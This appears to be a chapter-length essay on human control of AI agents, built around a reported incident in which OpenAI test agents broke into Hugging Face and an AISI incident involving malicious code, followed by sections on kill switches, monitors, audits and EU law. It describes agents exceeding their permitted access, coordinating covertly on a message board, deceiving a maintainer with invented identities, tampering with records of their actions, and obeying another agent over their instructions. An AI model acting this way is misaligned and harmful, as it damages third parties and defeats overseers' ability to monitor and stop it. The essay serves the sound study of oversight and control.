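Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including preparations on other companies' systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) dates them from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. That is an average of 163 an hour, or fewer than three a minute, so one reviewer who needed 20 seconds for each action could just about have kept up. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is about five a minute, which would have taken two reviewers. In practice, reviewers could not have done this because nobody had yet separated these actions from the ordinary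 activity around them, so the difficulty was in recognizing the attack and had little to do with how fast the agents reacted.

The attack was still quick by an organization's standards. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and July 11 was a Saturday.

OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) list several earlier signs:

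| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
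| July 5 | An alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face's monitoring picked up the break-in | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| July 19 | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

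OpenAI's staff therefore had two weeks to respond, counting from the alert of June 27, or six days counting from July 5. Either was long enough for people to react. The staff noticed a sign and acted on it without understanding what it meant. If the company had stopped the tests on June 27 and not resumed them until somebody could explain the agents' behavior, this attack would not have happened. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

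Hugging Face, the victim, ended the break-in before the agents' owner knew about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the compromise. But according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, the alert did not get the operators' attention, and nobody had reacted to several days of blocked attempts. About 58 hours passed between the first leak from a Hugging Face machine and the last recovered action. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

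When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

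The damage was smaller than it could have been. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all of which appeared to be connected with such tests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face was lucky, since it did not control which mode the agents used.

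### A reviewer who said no

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of a restricted environment.

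In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who had also become suspicious helped expose the agent by opening the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it. SC Media reports that he did this with help from Claude, which is made by the same company as the agent's model.

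The project accepts a change only when a person approves it, so the request had to wait for the maintainer. Nothing in the attack on Hugging Face had to wait for a person. The maintainer also had reason to look closely, since the project was his and the request came from a stranger, whereas people who approve their own agent's actions all day tend to stop reading. AISI still considers the margin narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

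AISI staff learned of the problem on July 28, when a security monitor detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert, but the unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had built nothing to monitor the test in real time. It also had not updated its internet access policy as the models became more capable.

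AISI's success would also be hard to copy, because it had to deal with only 122 runs of one challenge, all in its own research environment. Data leaving through an anonymity network is also an unusually clear warning sign.

### Ways to stop and undo

An owner who wants to stop a group of agents has several controls, and each depends on preparation:

| Control | What it does | What it needs | What it leaves behind |
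|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Ends access to accounts | A full list, including credentials the agents found for themselves | Copied data and new accounts |
| Cut network access | Ends contact with outside systems | Control of every route out | Anything already sent |
| Cap spending or rate | Slows the growth of harm | A limit the agents cannot change | Harm below the cap |
| Pause the whole group | Prevents further actions | A record of every running agent | Completed actions |
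| Restore a saved state | Repairs data and settings | An undamaged copy out of the agents' reach | Outside effects and the original flaw |

Revoking credentials works quickly if the owner knows which ones to revoke. In July the agents held some credentials that OpenAI had never issued and could not revoke, so Hugging Face had to revoke them. Short-lived credentials reduce the problem because a forgotten one stops working by itself. Kaspersky notes that one key at Hugging Face had registered 181 devices without setting off an alert, and recommends keys that work only once.

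Cutting a machine's network access is simple only if the machine has no legitimate need for a connection. OpenAI's test environment needed some access to install software. After the incident, the company at first blocked all outgoing traffic from these test systems. It now allows traffic only to a short list of approved destinations, with separate controls at different layers so that one failure should not let other traffic out. Even a complete block comes too late for data that agents have already sent, such as the private data they copied to public pages in July.

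Caps on spending and on the rate of action give people more time to intervene, as they do for the agents with action envelopes described earlier. At one action a minute, the 17,600 recovered actions would have taken 12 days instead of four and a half, but the extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the agents. Kaspersky suggests temporarily blocking or slowing any account whose errors rise sharply, which suits agents like these because most of their attempts failed.

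To pause a group of agents, the owner has to know where all its members are. OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on July 20 and by July 23 believed it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It found and stopped another version on July 29. The company is now building tools to halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task, so staff do not have to find them one by one.

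Restoring a saved state repairs data but not the fault that let agents damage it. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, it also erased the agents' message board. Agents reached the internet again within a day of the tests resuming and had a new message board later on July 8.

Anything agents leave behind can outlast all of these controls. On July 19, agents built on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the rebuilt service. At AISI, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had created. An owner therefore has to search for leftovers before restarting anything, which takes much longer than pressing a switch.

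### Testing the case against kill switches

*Regulating AI Agents* warns that kill switches may not work on agents. This warning is most convincing when the agents' actions are irreversible, because a kill switch prevents only actions that have not happened yet. A *rollback* returns a system to a saved state, but it repairs only what the owner controls and has saved.

Suppose an agent manages an online shop's prices. The shop made its last backup at 9:55, and an alarm sounds at 10:05. This illustrative timeline compares a person who halts the agent at 10:06 with one who comes back from a break and halts it at 10:12.

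| Time | What the agent does | Halt at 10:06 | Halt at 10:12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Sets 500 wrong prices | Restored from backup | No backup left |
| 10:02 | Emails a false offer to 300 customers | Too late | Too late |
| 10:04 | Pays a supplier $4,000 by mistake | Too late, unless the supplier returns it | Too late, unless the supplier returns it |
| 10:08 | Publishes customers' addresses | Prevented | Too late |
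| 10:10 | Deletes the backups | Prevented | Too late |

At 10:06, the kill switch and the rollback can prevent the two worst actions and repair the prices, although restoring the 9:55 backup also erases any genuine orders placed since then. By 10:12, they can do almost nothing except prevent any further actions by the agent.

The argument is too strong if it means that kill switches are useless for agents, but it is right about the e-mails and the payment. Both happened before the alarm, which left no time to stop them, even with a better switch. The shop can only limit such actions beforehand, by capping the number of e-mails and requiring approval for payments. It could also keep a backup that the agent has no permission to delete, so that it could repair the wrong prices even at 10:12.

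A rollback is even less useful when the damage is on somebody else's machines. OpenAI could rebuild its own systems, but the agents had compromised machines at Hugging Face, which had to rebuild them, replace its credentials and ask its users to check their accounts.

### Machines that watch agents

Since people did not recognize the attack in time, both companies now rely more on automated monitors. OpenAI's monitors check an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it acts, for signs such as deception or attempts to get around security. They were not running on the tests in July. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying this incident and improving its monitoring methods, and the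 next incident may look different.

A large group gives a monitor more chances to notice something. If a monitor recognizes only one misbehaving agent in ten, the chance that it catches at least one of 50 is

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%

This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but they probably aren't, because a monitor that misses what one agent is doing is likely to miss the same thing in the other 49.

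Monitors also help people investigate. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

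Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, staff who did not fully understand an alert let the test continue. The two steps can take an hour, which is still a long time for agents that averaged 320 recorded actions an hour on July 11. OpenAI is working on tools that end a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

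These monitors also need human oversight. Someone has to set the threshold for flagging a run, and this decision can matter more than any single alert. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flags 0.4% of them. If each of the 40 false alarms takes the full 30 minutes, staff spend 20 hours a day on them. A manager under pressure may then raise the threshold until the alerts stop, which also hides real problems. Someone also has to protect the monitor's evidence. In July, agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, although Greenblatt reports that the investigators saw no successful change to the original records behind their transcripts. A monitor built on a language model also reads text that the agents wrote, which could mislead it. A company therefore needs a named person who is responsible for the monitor's settings and for what it misses, and who does not gain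 from keeping the agents running.

### Instructions and the size of the group

Many people who run agents, like the experienced Claude Code users described earlier, now watch for trouble instead of checking each action. Their initial instructions therefore matter more, as the July incidents show. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people because it had not been clear that safety-trained models needed this instruction. In some runs, mistakes in AISI's instructions also misled agents into thinking they could not solve the task within the intended limits.

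OpenAI had a similar problem. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. Owners can also take the simpler step of removing impossible tasks and stating plainly that giving up is acceptable.

Better instructions seem to reduce harmful behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, and their tendency to break into other systems during the test fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. The number of agents still matters, because if participation in July had fallen a hundredfold, seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700.

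An agent may also receive messages from other agents that conflict with people's instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that recognized in its notes that an attack on a real company was unauthorized. It paused, then went ahead when another agent posted a "go" message with a six-minute deadline. Other agents declined to take part, but the group continued.

An alternative is to restrict large groups of agents directly. A simple model shows why size matters. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering some harmful technique in a day. If the agents are fully isolated, we expect 1.2 of them to have it by evening. If they share everything, a single discovery reaches the whole group, and

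chance of at least one discovery = 1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

expected number of agents with the technique = 1,200 × 0.70 ≈ 840

Splitting the same agents into 12 groups of 100 reduces each group's chance of getting the technique to about 9.5%, and the expected number of agents that get it to about 114. The agents do the same amount of work, but fewer of them benefit from each discovery. In a small group, halving the group's size roughly halves each agent's chance of getting the technique.

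This protection works only if the agents are actually separated. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate. A limit on how many agents run at once is easier to enforce than a ban on communication, because an owner can count agents without understanding what they write. But the limit slows the work, and a company with more ambitious competitors has a reason to relax it. It also covers only one owner's agents. Groups that form across companies are harder to limit, because no single company can see all the members or switch them all off.

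Owners can set different limits for different groups of agents. A group that edits documents in a closed system can be large, because restoring a backup will repair most of its mistakes. For agents that can reach other people's systems, it makes sense to start with a few and add more only while staff can still explain what the existing ones are doing. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to training, keeping its largest planned run on hold while it tests its safeguards on smaller runs.

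## Testing whether people are really in control

A company can have approval prompts, spending caps and a stop button and still be unable to prevent harm. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym tests in June 2026 but let them continue because they did not understand the alert. An auditor therefore has to check which controls people have and measure how well they use them.

To change an outcome, a person needs information, time, authority and means. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar list in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). That list also includes "fitting intentions," because someone who has everything else may still not want to step in.

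The table gives one measurement for each need. An *override* is a decision to reject or change what the machine proposed.

| The person needs | What the auditor does | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Plants faults and counts the share caught | Reviewers approve most of them |
| Time | Compares review times with a careful review, and reads them together with the override rate | Two-second reviews and almost no overrides |
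| Authority | Asks an outsider to reconstruct past decisions from the logs | Nobody can tell who decided, or managers reversed the overrides |
| Means | Times drills in which staff stop the machine | Stopping takes longer than the time budget |

### Taking the measurements

Security screeners already work with planted faults. A technique called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to their X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn afterwards whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends it to keep people alert, and it also shows how many threats they miss. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers was a test of this kind.

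Planting only a few faults gives an imprecise estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 68% to 99%, compared with roughly 85% to 94% if they catch 180 out of 200. The faults have to resemble real ones, and software has to block any planted action that a reviewer approves. It is best to plant faults all year, because reviewers who suddenly see many during an audit may be more alert than usual.

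Auditors should not assume that reviewers are well informed just because the screen shows an explanation. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. They chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation.

To judge whether reviewers have enough time, an auditor can measure how long experienced people take to do the same work carefully. The time needed depends on the task. Checking that a photo shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

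People who are formally allowed to override a machine may not be free to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An outsider can look for such problems by taking 20 past decisions, including some overrides, and trying to establish from the records what the machine proposed, what the reviewer saw, who decided and whether the decision stood.

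Chiodo and colleagues argue that as people become more involved in a machine's decisions, it gets harder to reconstruct how those decisions were made. When a person and a machine work on a decision together, it is fairer to hold the person responsible for the result, but explaining the result requires more detailed logs than in a system that only asks the person for a final yes or no.

A stop drill should start without warning, sometimes at night or on a weekend, and end only when the machine has taken its last action. Suppose the limit is five minutes, and staff stop the machine in 50 seconds in nine drills but need 11 minutes in the tenth because nobody on duty has the password. The average is under two minutes, even though one drill in ten failed. The auditor should also check the state the machine is left in, since an agent halted halfway through a database change may leave the data unusable.

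Intentions are harder to measure. In experiments on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An auditor can test for this by planting some faults that would benefit the company if let through.

### What a 0.1% override rate means

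People often cite a low override rate as evidence that a machine is reliable, or that its reviewers are asleep. It can mean either. These two illustrative offices have the same rate:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Overrides | 100 (0.1%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Machine's measured error rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Wrong proposals | 100 | 5,000 |
| Typical review time | 45 seconds | 2 seconds |
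| Time a careful review takes | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

When the override rate is no higher than the error rate, it puts a ceiling on what the reviewers can have caught:

largest possible share of errors caught = override rate / error rate

The reviewers in Office A may have caught every error, while those in Office B caught at most 2% and let at least 4,900 wrong decisions through. An auditor could become suspicious from the payroll alone, because Office A spends 1,250 hours a month on reviews, enough work for about eight people, and Office B spends 56.

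The ratio is only an upper limit because reviewers can also override correct proposals. If the reviewers in Office A spent two seconds on each decision, its good results would probably come from the machine, and nobody would know whether the reviewers could catch a new kind of error. Planting faults in the machine's proposals would test whether they could.

The error rate has to come from people who judge a random sample without seeing the machine's answer or the reviewer's. In a sample of 1,000 decisions from each office, they would expect to find about one error in Office A and 50 in Office B. That is enough to tell the offices apart, but not to show that Office A's reviewers are catching most errors. One error in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.6%, in which case the overrides caught less than a fifth of the errors.

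According to the EDPS, an outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong 5% of the time, the officers may have corrected all its mistakes. If it was wrong 20% of the time, they corrected at most a quarter of them. The 95% figure alone is not enough to tell how many mistakes they corrected. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting proposals at random.

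### Auditing the limits

When a machine acts within limits and nobody reviews its individual actions, an auditor can examine the limits instead:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who set the limit? | A named person who can explain it |
| Why this value? | Tests against past data, including bad days |
| How often does the machine reach it? | A record of blocked actions |
| Who may loosen it? | A list of past increases, with who asked and who agreed |
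| What will the machine do inside it? | A written forecast from before the launch |

The number of blocked actions is as ambiguous as the override rate. If no actions are blocked, the machine may be behaving well, or the limit may be far too loose or not working. An auditor can check whether the limit works by sending a harmless test action just above it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have failed this test because no automatic control enforced it. If a machine reaches its limit every day and staff grant an exception each time, the limit is just another approval prompt.

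A name in a settings file may not establish who set a limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits written by the deploying company alone can restrict what an agent has access to, but don't establish whose legal authority it acts under. It proposes registering each agent to an identified legal person and having software check the agent's actions against legal terms as it works. This design still needs testing in practice, but an auditor can already ask which person or company granted the authority and whether they were entitled to grant it.

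The forecast is probably the item companies most often lack. Take the bill-paying agent from earlier, with its limits of $500 per payment and $5,000 a day. Its owner predicts about 50 payments a week, totaling $8,000. In its first week the agent makes 190 payments totaling $19,000 without breaking any limit. There may be a good explanation, such as a backlog of invoices, but the owner did not know what they had authorized. The forecast reveals this within a week. Without one, an owner can easily look at the results and persuade themselves that they expected them.

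### Is setting a policy a form of control?

People who defend oversight of policies point out that we often control things by deciding in advance. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the temperature of a room without approving each thing the boiler does. If they had chosen 18 degrees, the room would be cooler. They would have less control if they had to approve each start of the boiler, because they would often be late or asleep. Likewise, a commander who orders a unit to hold a bridge controls what happens there from miles away. On this view, people control an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something different, however long beforehand they decided.

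Approving a particular case can also mean setting a small policy, since someone who approves a setup script authorizes every command inside it. Another advantage of rules is that other people can criticize them before anyone gets hurt. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes an old version of this dispute about judges, police officers and social workers. The public often wants rules for these officials, because discretion makes everyone depend on the morality of individuals.

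Opponents reply that a rule can sort cases only by features somebody thought of beforehand, and the feature that matters may not be among them. Adding an exception just makes a longer rule with the same weakness, and somebody still has to judge whether the exception applies. The thermostat works because temperature is almost all that matters and its mistakes are mild. The commander's order works because the soldiers who carry it out can hold their fire if an ambulance drives onto the bridge, even though the order did not mention ambulances. A machine given the same order might fire, so the order gives the commander less control over a machine than over soldiers.

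Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of a student who keeps doing badly in exams. A teacher who talks to the student may learn of an undiagnosed health problem, or of younger siblings who need care, and can extend deadlines, whereas a fixed standard would penalize the student. Some opponents of advance rules go further and believe that we owe people individual attention when we make serious decisions about them, even if a rule would have produced the same result.

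Speed makes the disagreement worse. Defenders of policies can say that a Patriot crew with less than 10 seconds has no real chance to judge the case, so requiring them to do so amounts to banning the machine. Opponents can agree and conclude that nobody should use such a machine. That is easier to accept for a weapon that attacks than for one that protects a barracks, because leaving a barracks undefended also gets people killed.

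Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing, do not favor either side outright. Tracking requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter. The thermostat does this well enough. Waddell & Reed's program did not, because it did not respond to the falling prices that the company wanted protection from. A person who judges each case can respond to a reason that nobody listed, but only if they are paying attention. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so having a person in the loop did not ensure that the person and the machine together tracked the danger.

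The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them accountable. Someone who set the machine's limits and correctly predicted its behavior meets this condition better than a reviewer who clicks through prompts. But people who set policy can also fail to meet it, as when the Army made automatic mode the default for Patriot and relied on crews to catch errors it had not told them about.

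An audit can test both tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the outcome to change with the facts of the case, which auditors can check by planting a fault. Tracing requires the person who set the limits to understand the machine, and the written forecast shows whether they did.

Neither condition settles whether we owe people individual attention. That question matters little for an order to sell shares but a great deal for a decision to stop somebody's welfare benefits. One reasonable compromise for benefits is to let a machine apply the policy, warn the person before the payments stop, and give an official the time and authority to reconsider the case. That compromise doesn't work for a missile, because nobody can usefully reconsider the decision after the missile hits.

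### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act leaves room for oversight of both actions and policies. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of its main provision on the subject. Companies that develop high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect malfunctions
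- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. For other systems, a person on the loop may be enough.

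The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use.

The two articles cover information, authority and means, but neither explicitly requires that overseers have enough time. A system that causes harm before anyone can stop it would hardly count as "effectively overseen," but the articles set no maximum time for stopping a system and no minimum share of faults that people must catch. An organization could describe its oversight convincingly without ever running a drill.

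These duties do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment system from 2026 without ever meeting Article 14, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

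The Act also misses most of the fast machines discussed so far. It exempts military systems such as Patriot. Its treatment of software agents depends on what they do. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) class an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but do not list one that writes and deploys code as such. They found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, and that the technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They advise developers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows and connected systems, which would also be a good basis for a forecast.

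The EDPS guidance is more specific than the Act, though the EDPS does not offer it as legal interpretation. It focuses on real-time oversight, in which a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. The EDPS asks organizations to give reviewers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and have outsiders audit the arrangement regularly. If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

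The guidance also suggests having two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If each misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. In practice, both may miss the same difficult cases, so an auditor should measure the pair's catch rate rather than calculate it.

The EDPS is more cautious about checking a sample of decisions afterwards, because the harm may already have happened and errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. This objection is fair for loans and benefits, where a person could have reviewed the decision first, but nobody can review a trade that takes milliseconds as it happens. The guidance itself quotes Bainbridge on this point. It also advises building in guardrails that halt a system in conditions it cannot handle, which is more useful for fast machines.

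### Critics of the human in the loop

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, more than half of them laws or proposed laws, and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to do things that most research suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which gives agencies a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to junior staff.

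Green would instead make an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, so the criticism does not extend to limits set in advance, and the proposed remedy is itself a form of oversight, applied to policies.

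Corrêa and colleagues accept that reviewers may rely too much on the machine and lack time or knowledge, but say an extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least for regulators. This reply works only if the safeguard does no harm. If an agency adopts a bad algorithm because a person will check it, the check does harm, as Green fears. A better reply is that some reviewers do catch serious problems, like the software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code. Green's proposal allows oversight that is backed by evidence, and planting faults for reviewers to find can supply that evidence. But approval before launch will not reveal problems that develop later, so the audits have to continue. Private companies also have no public body to provide the democratic review that Green proposes.

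In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) criticizes the same laws from the opposite direction, finding it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a person in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transportation. That evidence is a good reason to remove reviewers who add nothing, but a weaker reason to remove the people who can stop a system, because a good average record is weak evidence about rare failures.

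In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) object to the way lawmakers add a person to fix a machine's weaknesses. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap," after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." A combination may have the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths of both, as such lists suggest, with a slow person holding up a fast machine and the machine leaving the person too little time to think. The paper takes no side on whether machines or people should decide, and its three writers disagree about it among themselves.

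Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, as they already do for railroads and nuclear reactors, and to state what the person is there for. Someone may be there to correct errors, to slow the process down, to answer for the result or to protect the dignity of the people affected. The audit depends on that role, because a catch rate is the right measure for somebody who corrects errors but is of little use for judging somebody whose job is to hear appeals. But regulators would need detailed knowledge of each type of system, while a general law like the AI Act has to cover many at once. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of that Act as an example of what to avoid. Corrêa and colleagues, who studied the final version, still find that it only partly puts its aims for human oversight into practice.

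In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over the machine. She writes that this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by the EDPS).

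One reason for having human overseers, which Corrêa and colleagues describe, is that somebody has to be answerable, and a machine cannot pay compensation or fear punishment. But punishment only deters people who could have acted differently. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded them for issuing more notices, and blaming the staff would have left those targets in place.

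Operators are sometimes at fault. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that this had impaired her ability to react, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Blaming only the driver would have left Uber's other cars just as dangerous.

Audit records can help divide the blame. If drills showed that operators had three seconds for a decision that takes eight, whoever gave them the job is responsible. An operator who had a clear warning, enough time and a working stop button bears more of the blame. But a company could misuse a good test result by arguing that a reviewer who catches 95% of planted faults must have been careless to miss a real one. At that rate, a reviewer who sees 200 real faults in a year will miss about ten, even when working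 as carefully as in the test.
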